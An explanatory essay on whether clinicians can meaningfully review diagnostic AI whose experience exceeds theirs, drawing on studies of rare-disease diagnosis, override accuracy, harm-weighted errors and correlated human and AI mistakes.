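# Human review of AI whose diagnostic experience exceeds the reviewer's

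## What is being reviewed, and what would make the review a real check?

In human review of medical AI, a clinician examines the system's recommendation before it affects a patient. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., The BMJ, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. The software being reviewed is called decision support, a term that covers anything that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, from a warning that two drugs interact to a language model that proposes a diagnosis. Review assumes that the clinician can tell good advice from bad. That assumption is less secure when the software has learned from thousands of patients with a disease the clinician has never diagnosed.

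A case from the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, shows the difficulty. In 2023 Mike Busch, an insurance agent in his seventies, went there with shortness of breath and a feeling of weight on his chest. He suspected pneumonia, and his care team suspected heart failure. An algorithm that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical signals, pointed to cardiac amyloidosis, a rare disease in which abnormal proteins build up in the heart and stiffen it. Michael Ames, the nurse practitioner, had never diagnosed the condition. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, he recalled being "fairly shocked" and doubting the result. Further imaging confirmed the diagnosis of amyloidosis.

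That report gives the algorithm's result as a 98% probability. Mayo Clinic's *AI-ECG helps physicians detect hidden heart condition* gives it as a score of 98 on a scale from 0 to 100, which can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that about 98 of every 100 patients with such a score have the disease. Ames could order the imaging or set the score aside and treat Busch for ordinary heart failure, and he had little experience to help him judge which was right. He could not check the tracing by eye either, since the algorithm picks up what the Mayo cardiologist Paul Friedman calls "signals that are hidden to humans". The flag was confirmed and the story ended well, but one case does not show how often such flags are right, especially since Mayo developed the tool and hospitals publicise their successes.

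### From fixed rules to language models

Some decision support runs on rules written by people. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built decision trees into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020 to remind clinicians of the recommended steps for some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. The rules covered only a small part of what patients came in with, but they had an advantage for reviewers, because a clinician who doubted a reminder could look up the guideline behind it.

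According to the FDA's clearance record (2026), the ECG algorithm is a neural network that learned to separate the ECGs of 4,251 patients with confirmed cardiac amyloidosis from those of 45,730 patients without it. Nobody wrote down the pattern it uses. The version that the FDA cleared in April 2026 returns "Detected", "Not Detected" or "Error", and clinicians are to use the result together with their own judgment. Other programs do the same kind of work on images. Mayo Clinic's *AI-enhanced echocardiography improves early detection of amyloid buildup in the heart* describes one that looks for the same disease in a single video clip from a heart ultrasound.

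Language models work from text and can propose any disease mentioned in the text they have processed. In OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), experts ran a model over 376 cases that earlier investigation had left unsolved, and its leads produced 18 diagnoses, about one case in twenty. Another system, DeepRare, combines a language model with more than 40 specialised tools. According to the rare-disease organisation Global Genes, it returns a ranked list of diagnoses with a written account of why each one fits or does not. A written account gives the reviewer more to examine than the word "Detected" does, but it can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

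### Two directions of review

A clinician may review the AI's answer, or the AI may raise an objection to the clinician's.

Google's g-AMIE works in the former way. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it on 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients. The system interviews the patient by text without giving any diagnosis or advice, then drafts a clinical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. A primary care physician opens the case later, with the full transcript, and can edit any part of the note. The patient receives the message only if the physician signs it off, and the physician can ask for a follow-up consultation instead.

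Penda's current tool, AI Consult, reverses the arrangement by having a language model check the clinician's work. The clinician sees the patient and types notes as usual, and each time the clinician leaves an important field, such as diagnosis or medications, the model checks the record so far. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes the decision. One Kenyan clinician told WNYC of a child who "would have just gone home" without the tool; a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. As with Busch, this is a single success. A randomised trial of AI Consult with 9,691 patients, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found no significant difference in treatment failure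 within 14 days.

The effect of careless review depends on whether the clinician is checking the AI or the AI is checking the clinician. A physician who signs a g-AMIE draft without reading it passes the AI's mistakes on to the patient, while a clinician who dismisses a red alert from AI Consult without reading it leaves their own mistake in place. Busch's case resembled AI Consult because his team already had a working diagnosis. If Ames had ignored the ECG result, treatment for heart failure would have gone ahead.

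Timing also matters when the AI checks the clinician's work. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing them, so Penda moved the check earlier.

Clinicians don't always simply accept or reject the AI's advice. In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The number of overrides therefore depends heavily on whether the partial cases are counted. When the disease is unfamiliar, a clinician may also doubt the AI's recommendation without having an alternative to it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes disagreement as a clash between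 the AI's recommendation and the course of action the clinician has in mind. Ames had heart failure in mind, which amyloidosis can cause. He had doubts about amyloidosis but no competing opinion.

Both arrangements put one patient's case in front of one clinician. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this real-time oversight and distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which staff follow the AI's performance across many cases and may redesign or retrain it. The difference is large for a rare disease, because a clinician who meets one case in a career sees too few of the AI's answers to notice if it tends to be wrong.

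### The terms of measurement

Studies of human review rely on a small vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A clinician's decision not to follow an alert or an AI recommendation | A red alert questions an antibiotic, and the clinician prescribes it anyway |
| Reference standard | The later test, outcome or expert panel against which both AI and clinician are scored | The imaging that confirmed Busch's amyloidosis |
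| Sensitivity | The share of people with the disease whom the system flags | The ECG algorithm flagged 78.9% of patients with cardiac amyloidosis |
| Specificity | The share of people without the disease whom the system leaves unflagged | The ECG algorithm left 91.2% of the other patients unflagged |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged patients who have the disease | Of every 100 patients whom the ultrasound program flagged, 78 had the disease |
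| Automation bias | The tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny | A physician signs a drafted diagnosis without opening the transcript |

The ECG figures come from the FDA record, which draws on 25,525 patients at four US health systems, and the ultrasound figure comes from Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic uses AI to catch rare heart failure*. For a clinician with a positive result, the figure that matters is positive predictive value. A value measured in one group of patients may not hold in another, because it falls as the disease becomes rarer among the patients tested, even if the software stays the same.

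All these numbers depend on the accuracy of the reference standard. Before reanalyzing the 376 unsolved cases, the research team tried the model on 20 test cases and scored 19 of its answers as correct. JMIR reports that when the researchers rechecked the remaining case, they found the model had flagged a second diagnosis that the clinicians had missed. The ECG study may contain similar errors. Its comparison group consisted of patients with related conditions and no diagnosis of cardiac amyloidosis. Doctors often mistake the disease for other heart trouble, so some of those patients may have had it, and a correct flag on one of them would have counted as a false alarm. Scores for overrides have the same problem, because when the record is wrong, a clinician who dismissed a correct alert appears to have been right.

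### Better at the same cases, or acquainted with more diseases

An AI may surpass its reviewer by being more accurate on cases that both can judge. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a program that highlights suspected bleeding on head CT scans. Even if the program makes fewer mistakes than the radiologist who reviews it, the radiologist has read many such scans and can form an opinion about the highlighted region.

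Ames, by contrast, had never diagnosed the disease, while the algorithm had learned from 4,251 confirmed cases. A specialist from Mayo's amyloidosis clinic could not have seen the hidden pattern in the tracing either, but would have known how the disease usually presents, which conditions resemble it and which tests confirm or rule it out. Ames lacked that familiarity with the disease, and skill at reading ECGs would not have given it to him.

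This breadth does not guarantee accuracy. Global Genes reports that the test of DeepRare covered 2,919 rare diseases, far more than any clinician could know firsthand, and that the system ranked the true diagnosis first in just over 57% of cases. Its top suggestion was therefore wrong about two times in five. Rare diseases also leave few records, images and tissue samples to learn from, so a system may cover thousands of diseases but have learned from only a handful of cases of some of them. Xiao Peng, a clinical geneticist quoted by To Vima, considers current tools better at generating leads than at making diagnoses.

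The argument for deferring to a system with a better record depends on that system being reliable for the patient at hand. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out the argument: if a source reliably outperforms you, your best route to a correct view is to replace your own reasons with its answer. A reviewer who followed this fully would have nothing to do but sign. But an average can mislead about how reliable the system is for a particular patient. In the FDA record, the ECG algorithm's sensitivity ranges from 87.6% for one form of cardiac amyloidosis to 69.4% for a hereditary form, and it drops to 66.2% in patients with a body mass index of 35 or more. A radiologist can compare a program's record with their own. Ames had no record with this disease, so he would have had to rely on published figures to judge the algorithm's reliability.

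### What a reviewer needs

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* states explicitly that a clinician's presence is not enough to make a review real. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat the main purpose of oversight as reducing risk. A person can reliably do that only if some available action would avert the harm, and if the person knows of the danger and the action, is able to carry it out, and wants to. From this they derive four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They hold that oversight can be more or less effective, and that how effective it must be depends on the setting.

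*Causal power* is the ability to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The AI's wider experience mostly doesn't affect this condition, since Ames could still order imaging or decline to. But the power can be hard to use. Toro-Tobon and colleagues imagine an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the endocrinologist must document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy, and is exposed to liability if the nodule proves to be cancer. Sterz and colleagues distinguish unattractive options from unreal ones, so by their test the endocrinologist still has causal power.

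*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it, and this is where the AI's greater experience weakens the review most. Sterz and colleagues write that physicians with substantial expertise in a disease will know better when a system has misdiagnosed it. They also note the irony that developers build many such systems to overcome human shortcomings, and the humans with those shortcomings end up supervising them.

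But the condition does not demand perfect knowledge. Ames needed to know that imaging could confirm or rule out amyloidosis and was worth doing, but he did not need to be able to diagnose it from an ECG. If the imaging had been dangerous, or unavailable at his clinic, he would have had to judge the flag itself, which he was poorly equipped to do.

Proposals for better oversight tend to concentrate on knowledge of the software. In an article presented in Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen ask for knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. The EU's AI Act also calls for overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations. A clinician could meet all these demands, and even know the system's sensitivity in each group of patients, and still not recognise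 the disease. This gap also undermines handover, the least demanding of the aims that Gaube and colleagues set for oversight, in which a human takes charge when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Handover requires someone who can do the job, and when the clinician has never seen the disease, that person may be a specialist in another hospital.

*Self-control* includes the capacity to keep one's attention on the task. The AI's accuracy threatens this more than its breadth does. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is most likely with a system that performs well, because it is then rational to direct one's attention elsewhere, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Work pressure also makes it harder to stay attentive. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a Lancet viewpoint, which HIFA's *Who's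 really in the loop* (2026) summarises, that review in hospitals often becomes cursory approval because reviewers lack time.

*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly, and inexperience can weaken this motivation indirectly. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to have no good explanation for an override may let the AI's output stand, particularly if each override requires a report. The endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule can at least point to what the ultrasound shows. If Ames had dismissed the score of 98, he could have written little more than that he had never seen a case.

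## How far does AI now exceed the clinicians who review it?

Most clinicians would be in Ames's position with most rare diseases. There are more than 7,000 of these diseases, and more than 300 million people worldwide have one, according to Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*. If those patients were spread evenly across the diseases, each disease would affect about 43,000 people, or one person in 190,000. A family doctor who looked after 10,000 different people over a career would have about 370 patients with a rare disease, but only about a one in twenty chance of meeting a patient with any particular one. An emergency physician who saw ten times as many people would still have less than an even chance.

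This rough estimate overstates the doctor's experience because it divides patients evenly among the diseases. A few of the more common rare diseases account for a large part of the 300 million, so those 370 patients would have far fewer than 370 different diseases, and many other diseases are much rarer than one in 190,000. Specialists see more cases because patients are referred to them, but only in their own field. A doctor may also meet a patient without recognising the disease. Zhao and colleagues write that patients often wait more than five years for a diagnosis, after repeated referrals and misdiagnoses.

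Exposure is still only a proxy for skill. The better evidence comes from studies that give clinicians and an AI the same cases.

### DeepRare against rare-disease physicians

DeepRare accepts a case as a free-text description, genetic test results, or a list of terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for patients' abnormal features. Separate software agents handle different tasks, such as consulting current medical sources. DeepRare links its reasons for each diagnosis to published evidence, and expert reviewers mostly endorsed its reasoning.

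In tests that used the standard terms, the system's first answer was correct 57% of the time, nearly 24 percentage points above the next best method. On 168 cases that also had genetic data, Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of 69.1%, against 55.9% for Exomiser, an established program that ranks a patient's genetic variants by how well they explain the symptoms.

The comparison with people was smaller. Five rare-disease physicians worked on 163 cases, and their first answer was right in 54.6% of them (roughly 89), against 64.4% (roughly 105) for DeepRare. If the two scores had come from separate sets of patients, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, wide enough to include no difference. Both sides had the same cases, which usually narrows the margin, but a lead of 16 cases is not large. The lead could also depend on what the physicians were allowed to look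 up, since textbooks and online references added 14 points to the doctors' score in the Microsoft study described below.

Even so, the AI at least matched these physicians, who work with rare diseases. A general clinician reviewing DeepRare's answers would presumably be further behind.

In the test, somebody had already examined each patient, noticed what was abnormal and described it correctly, which for many patients takes years. Every patient also had a rare disease, whereas a clinic has to pick out the few who do from many with ordinary complaints. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which compares DeepRare with another rare-disease system, says DeepRare covers 3,134 diseases, less than half of those known. The published accuracy offers little reassurance to a reviewer whose patient has one of the others.

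### Microsoft's simulated consultations

DeepRare works from findings that someone else has collected, whereas Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to gather its own. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts it with earlier medical models, which typically receive all the symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once. MAI-DxO starts with two or three sentences, for instance that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. It then gathers more information through questions and tests before giving a single diagnosis.

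"DxO" stands for Diagnostic Orchestrator, a program that makes one language model play several doctors in turn. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) describes five roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for a test that could disprove it. A fourth objects to expensive tests that are unlikely to add much information, and the fifth checks the panel's work for inconsistencies.

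Physicians worked under the same rules as the AI. A second language model, the gatekeeper, held the full case file and released a finding only when specifically asked for it. A third, the judge, scored the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct because such a diagnosis would have led to largely the same treatment. When Microsoft's own physicians marked 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

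EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results published in *Science* in October 2026. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

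Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) fairly objected in *AI vs doctors* that the 21 generalists in an earlier version of the study, who scored 20%, had to work without textbooks, colleagues or imaging resources. In the newer results, references closed about a quarter of the gap on the hard cases, but these results don't address the lack of colleagues. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that cases this difficult normally go to specialists or teams, and neither took part. The 36% therefore probably understates what a hospital can do with such a patient. It is a better guide to what one generalist can do alone with an AI's answer on the screen, and much human review is done this way in practice.

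Spending more on tests does not explain the AI's lead. In the 2025 version, the physicians' estimated costs averaged $2,963 per case, while one configuration of MAI-DxO was right in 79.9% of cases at $2,397 per case.

Most of the AI's lead doesn't come from the orchestrator either. According to Begeek, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a simple prompt, and Microsoft's orchestrator added a little over four points while cutting the cost. It helped other models more, raising GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, from about 72% to almost 87% and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to almost 69%. It made almost no difference to the stronger models on the emergency cases. A hospital can therefore have this problem without a special diagnostic product, because a general-purpose model is already well ahead of a generalist on these cases.

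The models may have trained on some of the hard cases and their answers, which the journal published between 2017 and 2025. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases partly for this reason, but newer models are more likely to have trained on those too. Two results give reason to doubt that memorization accounts for much of the models' accuracy. GPT-5.5 on its own did worse than the older GPT-5, although it had more opportunity to learn the cases. The AI also kept most of its accuracy on the emergency set, which *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) built from hospital records that researchers need credentials to open.

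The simulation is also easier than a clinic in other ways. The gatekeeper reports examination findings in words, so nobody has to hear a faint murmur or decide whether a rash matters. When someone ordered a test that the real patient had not had, the gatekeeper invented a plausible result, because pilot studies had shown that "Not Available" gave away which lines of inquiry were wrong. A panel of physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight and found none that leaked the diagnosis. Inventing results makes the comparison fair, but in an ordinary hospital a scan may be weeks away and the patient may have forgotten a past illness that explains the symptoms. The hard cases are also unusual, because each one ends in a settled diagnosis and anyone who knows the journal's case series expects a puzzle.

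### Records from an emergency department

The most recent comparison using real patients comes from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and appeared in *Science* in April 2026. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments, some using real emergency department cases. In one case, the model read the patient's records and suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, might explain the illness, which proved correct.

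The patients were real, but the hospital had already treated them, and the model worked from what staff had chosen to record. If a nurse had not recorded the history of lupus, the model could not have found it. The model was also old by the standards of late 2026. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) identifies it as o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the result probably understates what current systems can do with the same records.

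The gap could also widen without any improvement in AI if clinicians lose skill. Tanner quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, who asked whether that would happen once AI could diagnose difficult cases more accurately than clinicians do.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which consenting patients would receive their normal treatment and also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers would then compare its assessment with the physicians'. EconoTimes does not give a start date.

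### Is the lead wider for rare diseases?

One would expect so, since rarity is what deprives clinicians of experience. The scores do not line up that way.

| Cases | Clinicians | AI correct | Clinicians correct | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 163 rare-disease cases | Rare-disease physicians | 64.4% | 54.6% | 9.8 points |
| 304 very hard cases | Generalists with references | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
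| 304 very hard cases | Generalists without references | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| More typical emergency cases | Generalists | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

In Microsoft's study, the AI's lead grows with difficulty, almost entirely because the physicians did worse on harder cases. The AI scored about the same on the hard and emergency sets, while physicians with references scored 11 points lower on the hard set. But difficult cases don't always involve rare diseases. The hard set includes both Covid-19 pneumonia and a newborn whose low blood sugar was caused by a hormonally active tumour, and a common disease that presents unusually can be as hard to diagnose as a rare one.

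The AI's lead in the table is smallest for the only set in which every patient had a rare disease. The most likely reason is that DeepRare was compared with physicians who knew the field. The AI was also weaker on this set, with more than a third of its first answers wrong. The table isn't enough to confirm the reason, because its rows cover different systems that received different information about different patients. Confirming it would take a study that gave the same doctors and the same AI both rare and common diseases. Until then, the more cautious reading is that the size of the lead depends heavily on how well the reviewer knows the disease. Neither the 10-point lead nor the 47-point lead measures the gap for a nurse practitioner who has never seen a case of amyloidosis.

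Clinicians did not outperform the AI overall in any of these comparisons. Their surest advantage is in work that had already been done for both sides before the tests, such as examining the patient, getting a usable history and noticing that something is odd enough to record. An AI that reads a chart depends on someone having done this work well.

Clinicians may have a second advantage in keeping several possibilities open. Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard tested language models on separate stages of clinical reasoning, and HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing a differential, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. M3 Global Research describes the same weakness as a tendency to settle on one diagnosis too early. MAI-DxO has a role dedicated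 to challenging the leading diagnosis, and a clinician could in principle do the same for a system without one. But clinicians aren't necessarily good at this stage just because models are poor at it, and when the disease is rare, an inexperienced reviewer would struggle to list the alternatives.

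## When can a less accurate reviewer improve a more accurate AI?

A clinician who is right less often than the AI can still improve on it, as long as they correct more of its answers than they make wrong. If the generalists in Microsoft's study had reviewed the AI and always replaced its diagnosis with their own, the score on the hard cases would have dropped from 83% to 36%. If they had changed its answer only when it was wrong and they were right, the score could only have gone up. Whether review helps therefore depends on who is right when the two disagree and on whether the reviewer knows when to defer to the AI, so the reviewer's overall accuracy isn't enough to predict it.

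Two rates capture this. The catch rate, c, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. The false-override rate, f, is the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer replaces with a wrong one. If the AI alone is right in a share a of cases, then

accuracy after review = a + c(1 − a) − fa

The reviewer corrects the AI's errors in a share c(1 − a) of cases and spoils its correct answers in a share fa. Review raises accuracy only if the first share is larger, so f must be less than c(1 − a)/a.

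Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer with a catch rate of 30% corrects 30 of its 100 errors. If the same reviewer has a false-override rate of 5%, they also spoil 45 of the 900 correct answers, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. Accuracy falls even though the reviewer leaves 95% of the correct answers alone, because there are nine times as many correct answers to spoil as errors to fix. As the AI improves, that ratio rises, so for a given catch rate, the false-override rate a reviewer can have without lowering accuracy shrinks quickly.

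| Per 1,000 cases | AI 90% accurate | AI 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors corrected at a 30% catch rate | 30 | 6 |
| Correct answers spoiled at a 5% false-override rate | 45 | 49 |
| Accuracy after review | 88.5% | 93.7% |
| Break-even false-override rate | 3.3% | 0.6% |

With the more accurate AI, review lowers accuracy if the reviewer mistakenly overrides more than one in every 163 correct answers. The same condition can be stated as override accuracy, the share of overrides in which the clinician's answer matches the reference standard. Review raises accuracy only when this share is above half, leaving out overrides that replace one wrong answer with another, since they don't affect accuracy. At 90% AI accuracy, 75 overrides changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, and the clinician was right in 30 of them, or 40%. These rates are illustrative,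 and actual rates can only come from records of real overrides.

An experiment outside medicine suggests that less accurate reviewers may have little room to improve a more accurate AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people without special expertise on questions on subjects such as fact-checking and detecting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority of the people on 49.9%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%, which implies that the reverse happened about three times as often. Choosing correctly between the two every time would have given a score of nearly 78%. The best real method, which chose between the answers according to how confident each side was, scored 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone of about four questions in 952, which could easily be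 chance.

Experts working in their own field might do better, and the outcome also varies with the task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues combined human and AI ratings in a similar way on fact-checking alone, and the combination beat either alone. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), such gains require people and AI to make different errors, and a way to exploit the difference. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people knew some answers that the AI lacked, but the confidence scores were a poor guide to which ones.

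### Weighing errors by harm

A reviewer can lower an AI's accuracy and still reduce harm, because accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a needless blood test. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of the AI's diagnoses, corrects 30 errors and makes 45 correct answers wrong. Accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points. Suppose also that missing a serious disease does ten units of harm and a minor error does one. If 10 of the corrected errors are missed serious diseases and the other 20 are minor, the corrections prevent 120 units of harm. If all 45 new errors are minor, they add 45 units, so the review reduces harm by 75 units overall.

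The result depends on which answers the reviewer spoils. If nine of the 45 were correct diagnoses of a serious disease that the reviewer rejected, the spoiled answers would add 126 units and review would do more harm than good.

There is no agreed way to weigh a missed cancer against an unneeded biopsy. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on the economics of checking AI drafts, handles a similar difficulty by calculating the threshold at which the decision changes. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks, it is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. For the reviewer in the table, the equivalent threshold is a ratio of harms. When the AI is 90% accurate, the errors the reviewer catches must be at least 1.5 times as harmful, on average, as the ones the reviewer introduces. At 98%, they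 must be about eight times as harmful.

A reviewer who overrides the AI by ordering one more safe test will meet that condition more easily than one who overrides it by dismissing a diagnosis. Acting on Ames's doubts would have been the riskier choice, since following a false flag would only have led to some imaging for the patient. So when an alert concerns a treatable rare disease, the case for overriding it can be weaker when errors are weighted by harm than accuracy alone suggests.

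### Errors that the reviewer shares with the AI

A reviewer can't readily catch an error they would have made themselves, though the AI's answer may prompt them to look further. Shared errors, which are cases that both the AI and the reviewer working alone get wrong, therefore limit the catch rate.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) develops the theory for mammograms, where software marks suspicious areas and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. When the two look for a cancer separately, the probability that both miss it is the product of their individual miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for the reader.

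Correlation between the AI's errors and the reviewer's can greatly reduce how many of the AI's errors the reviewer can catch. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a clinician working alone is wrong in 40%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 4% of cases, and the clinician would be right in 60 of every 100 cases the AI gets wrong. If both were wrong in 7% of cases (a covariance of 0.03), the clinician would be right in only 30. A reviewer who catches 30% of the AI's errors would then be catching every error they could have diagnosed correctly alone.

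Strigini and colleagues give an invented but realistic example in which the reader catches 82% of the easy cancers the software misses and 10% of the difficult ones. Reducing the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth, when these make up 90% of all the cancers, lowers the final miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Improving the software therefore helps more on the cancers the reader is bad at catching, even though they are less common.

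Engineers hoped N-version programming would avoid shared errors by having several teams write the same program separately. A vote among the versions is meant to mask any one version's mistakes. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the idea in 1986 with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Individually, 23 of the programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been unrelated, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The students named much the same parts of the problem as the hardest, and more than one made the same mistake of checking only one of the two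 angles at which three points form a straight line.

Shared errors limit the benefit of a second opinion without removing it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, though much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program that had failed 10,469 times. Voting removed mistakes peculiar to one program but left most of the shared ones, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests, close to the 429 joint failures.

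Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, find it plausible that a clinician and a language model have less in common than two programs do, since clinicians get tired and models invent facts, but they warn against relying on this difference. Models learn from text that people wrote and may pick up the habits of thought that mislead clinicians, and in mammography the lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI.

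The best direct comparison in medicine is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), which tested physicians and five language models on 2,133 written cases. Four of the five models beat the average physician, but when a model's five suggestions left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time. A formula that merged one physician's list with one model's did better than either list alone. Models also agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong, so a second model may be a poorer check than its accuracy suggests.

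But the errors did overlap. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only about 30% of those the best model missed and about 38% of those the weakest model missed. This is what one would expect if a better model's remaining errors are concentrated in harder cases. If the pattern holds, a reviewer's catch rate will fall when the hospital upgrades its AI, and the 98% column in the table above is too favorable to the reviewer. The models in that comparison included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind current ones. A formula also merged the physicians' and models' answers, so no physician had to decide whether to defer to a model.

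Inexperienced reviewers appear to have less to contribute when the disease is rare. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature, on the same 82 hormone-disorder cases, grouped by how common the disease was. Junior specialists were right in 34.6% of cases overall, but in only 25.6% of those involving diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. PULSE was right in 57.3% overall and showed no significant decline with rarity, though 82 cases are too few to rule one out. The single senior specialist was right in 65.9%, which was not significantly different from PULSE's score.

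For the rarest diseases, then, a junior specialist would have had fewer correct answers to offer when the AI was wrong, and more wrong ones that could replace its correct diagnoses. The harm from those wrong answers depends on whether the reviewer abandons them. When five junior specialists reconsidered their diagnoses after seeing PULSE's output, they corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors in cases where they and PULSE had disagreed. PULSE may also have been wrong in some of the cases where they kept their errors.

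An error that the reviewer and the AI share matters less for a sore throat than for a treatable cancer. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals that measure the overlap in errors to set a stricter limit on it for cases where a mistake could do serious harm.

### Why a rational reviewer checks less as errors become rarer

The table keeps the catch rate at 30% as the AI improves, but a reviewer with other patients waiting has reason to let it drop. Lijo treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only if the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by the harm that catching it would prevent, is greater than the value of using that minute elsewhere.

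In the paper's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if missed. Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes, so checking saves time overall only if more than 5/590 of drafts, or about 0.85%, contain an error. Above that threshold, the best checking time in minutes is 5 ln(p/0.85%), where p is the share of drafts that contain an error.

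For an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, that comes to about 12 minutes per draft, enough to find roughly 92% of the errors. For an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, it comes to about four minutes, enough to find roughly 58%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Until the AI's error rate drops below the threshold, a better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the final result more accurate. The calculation favors the reviewer by assuming that checking never makes a correct answer wrong.

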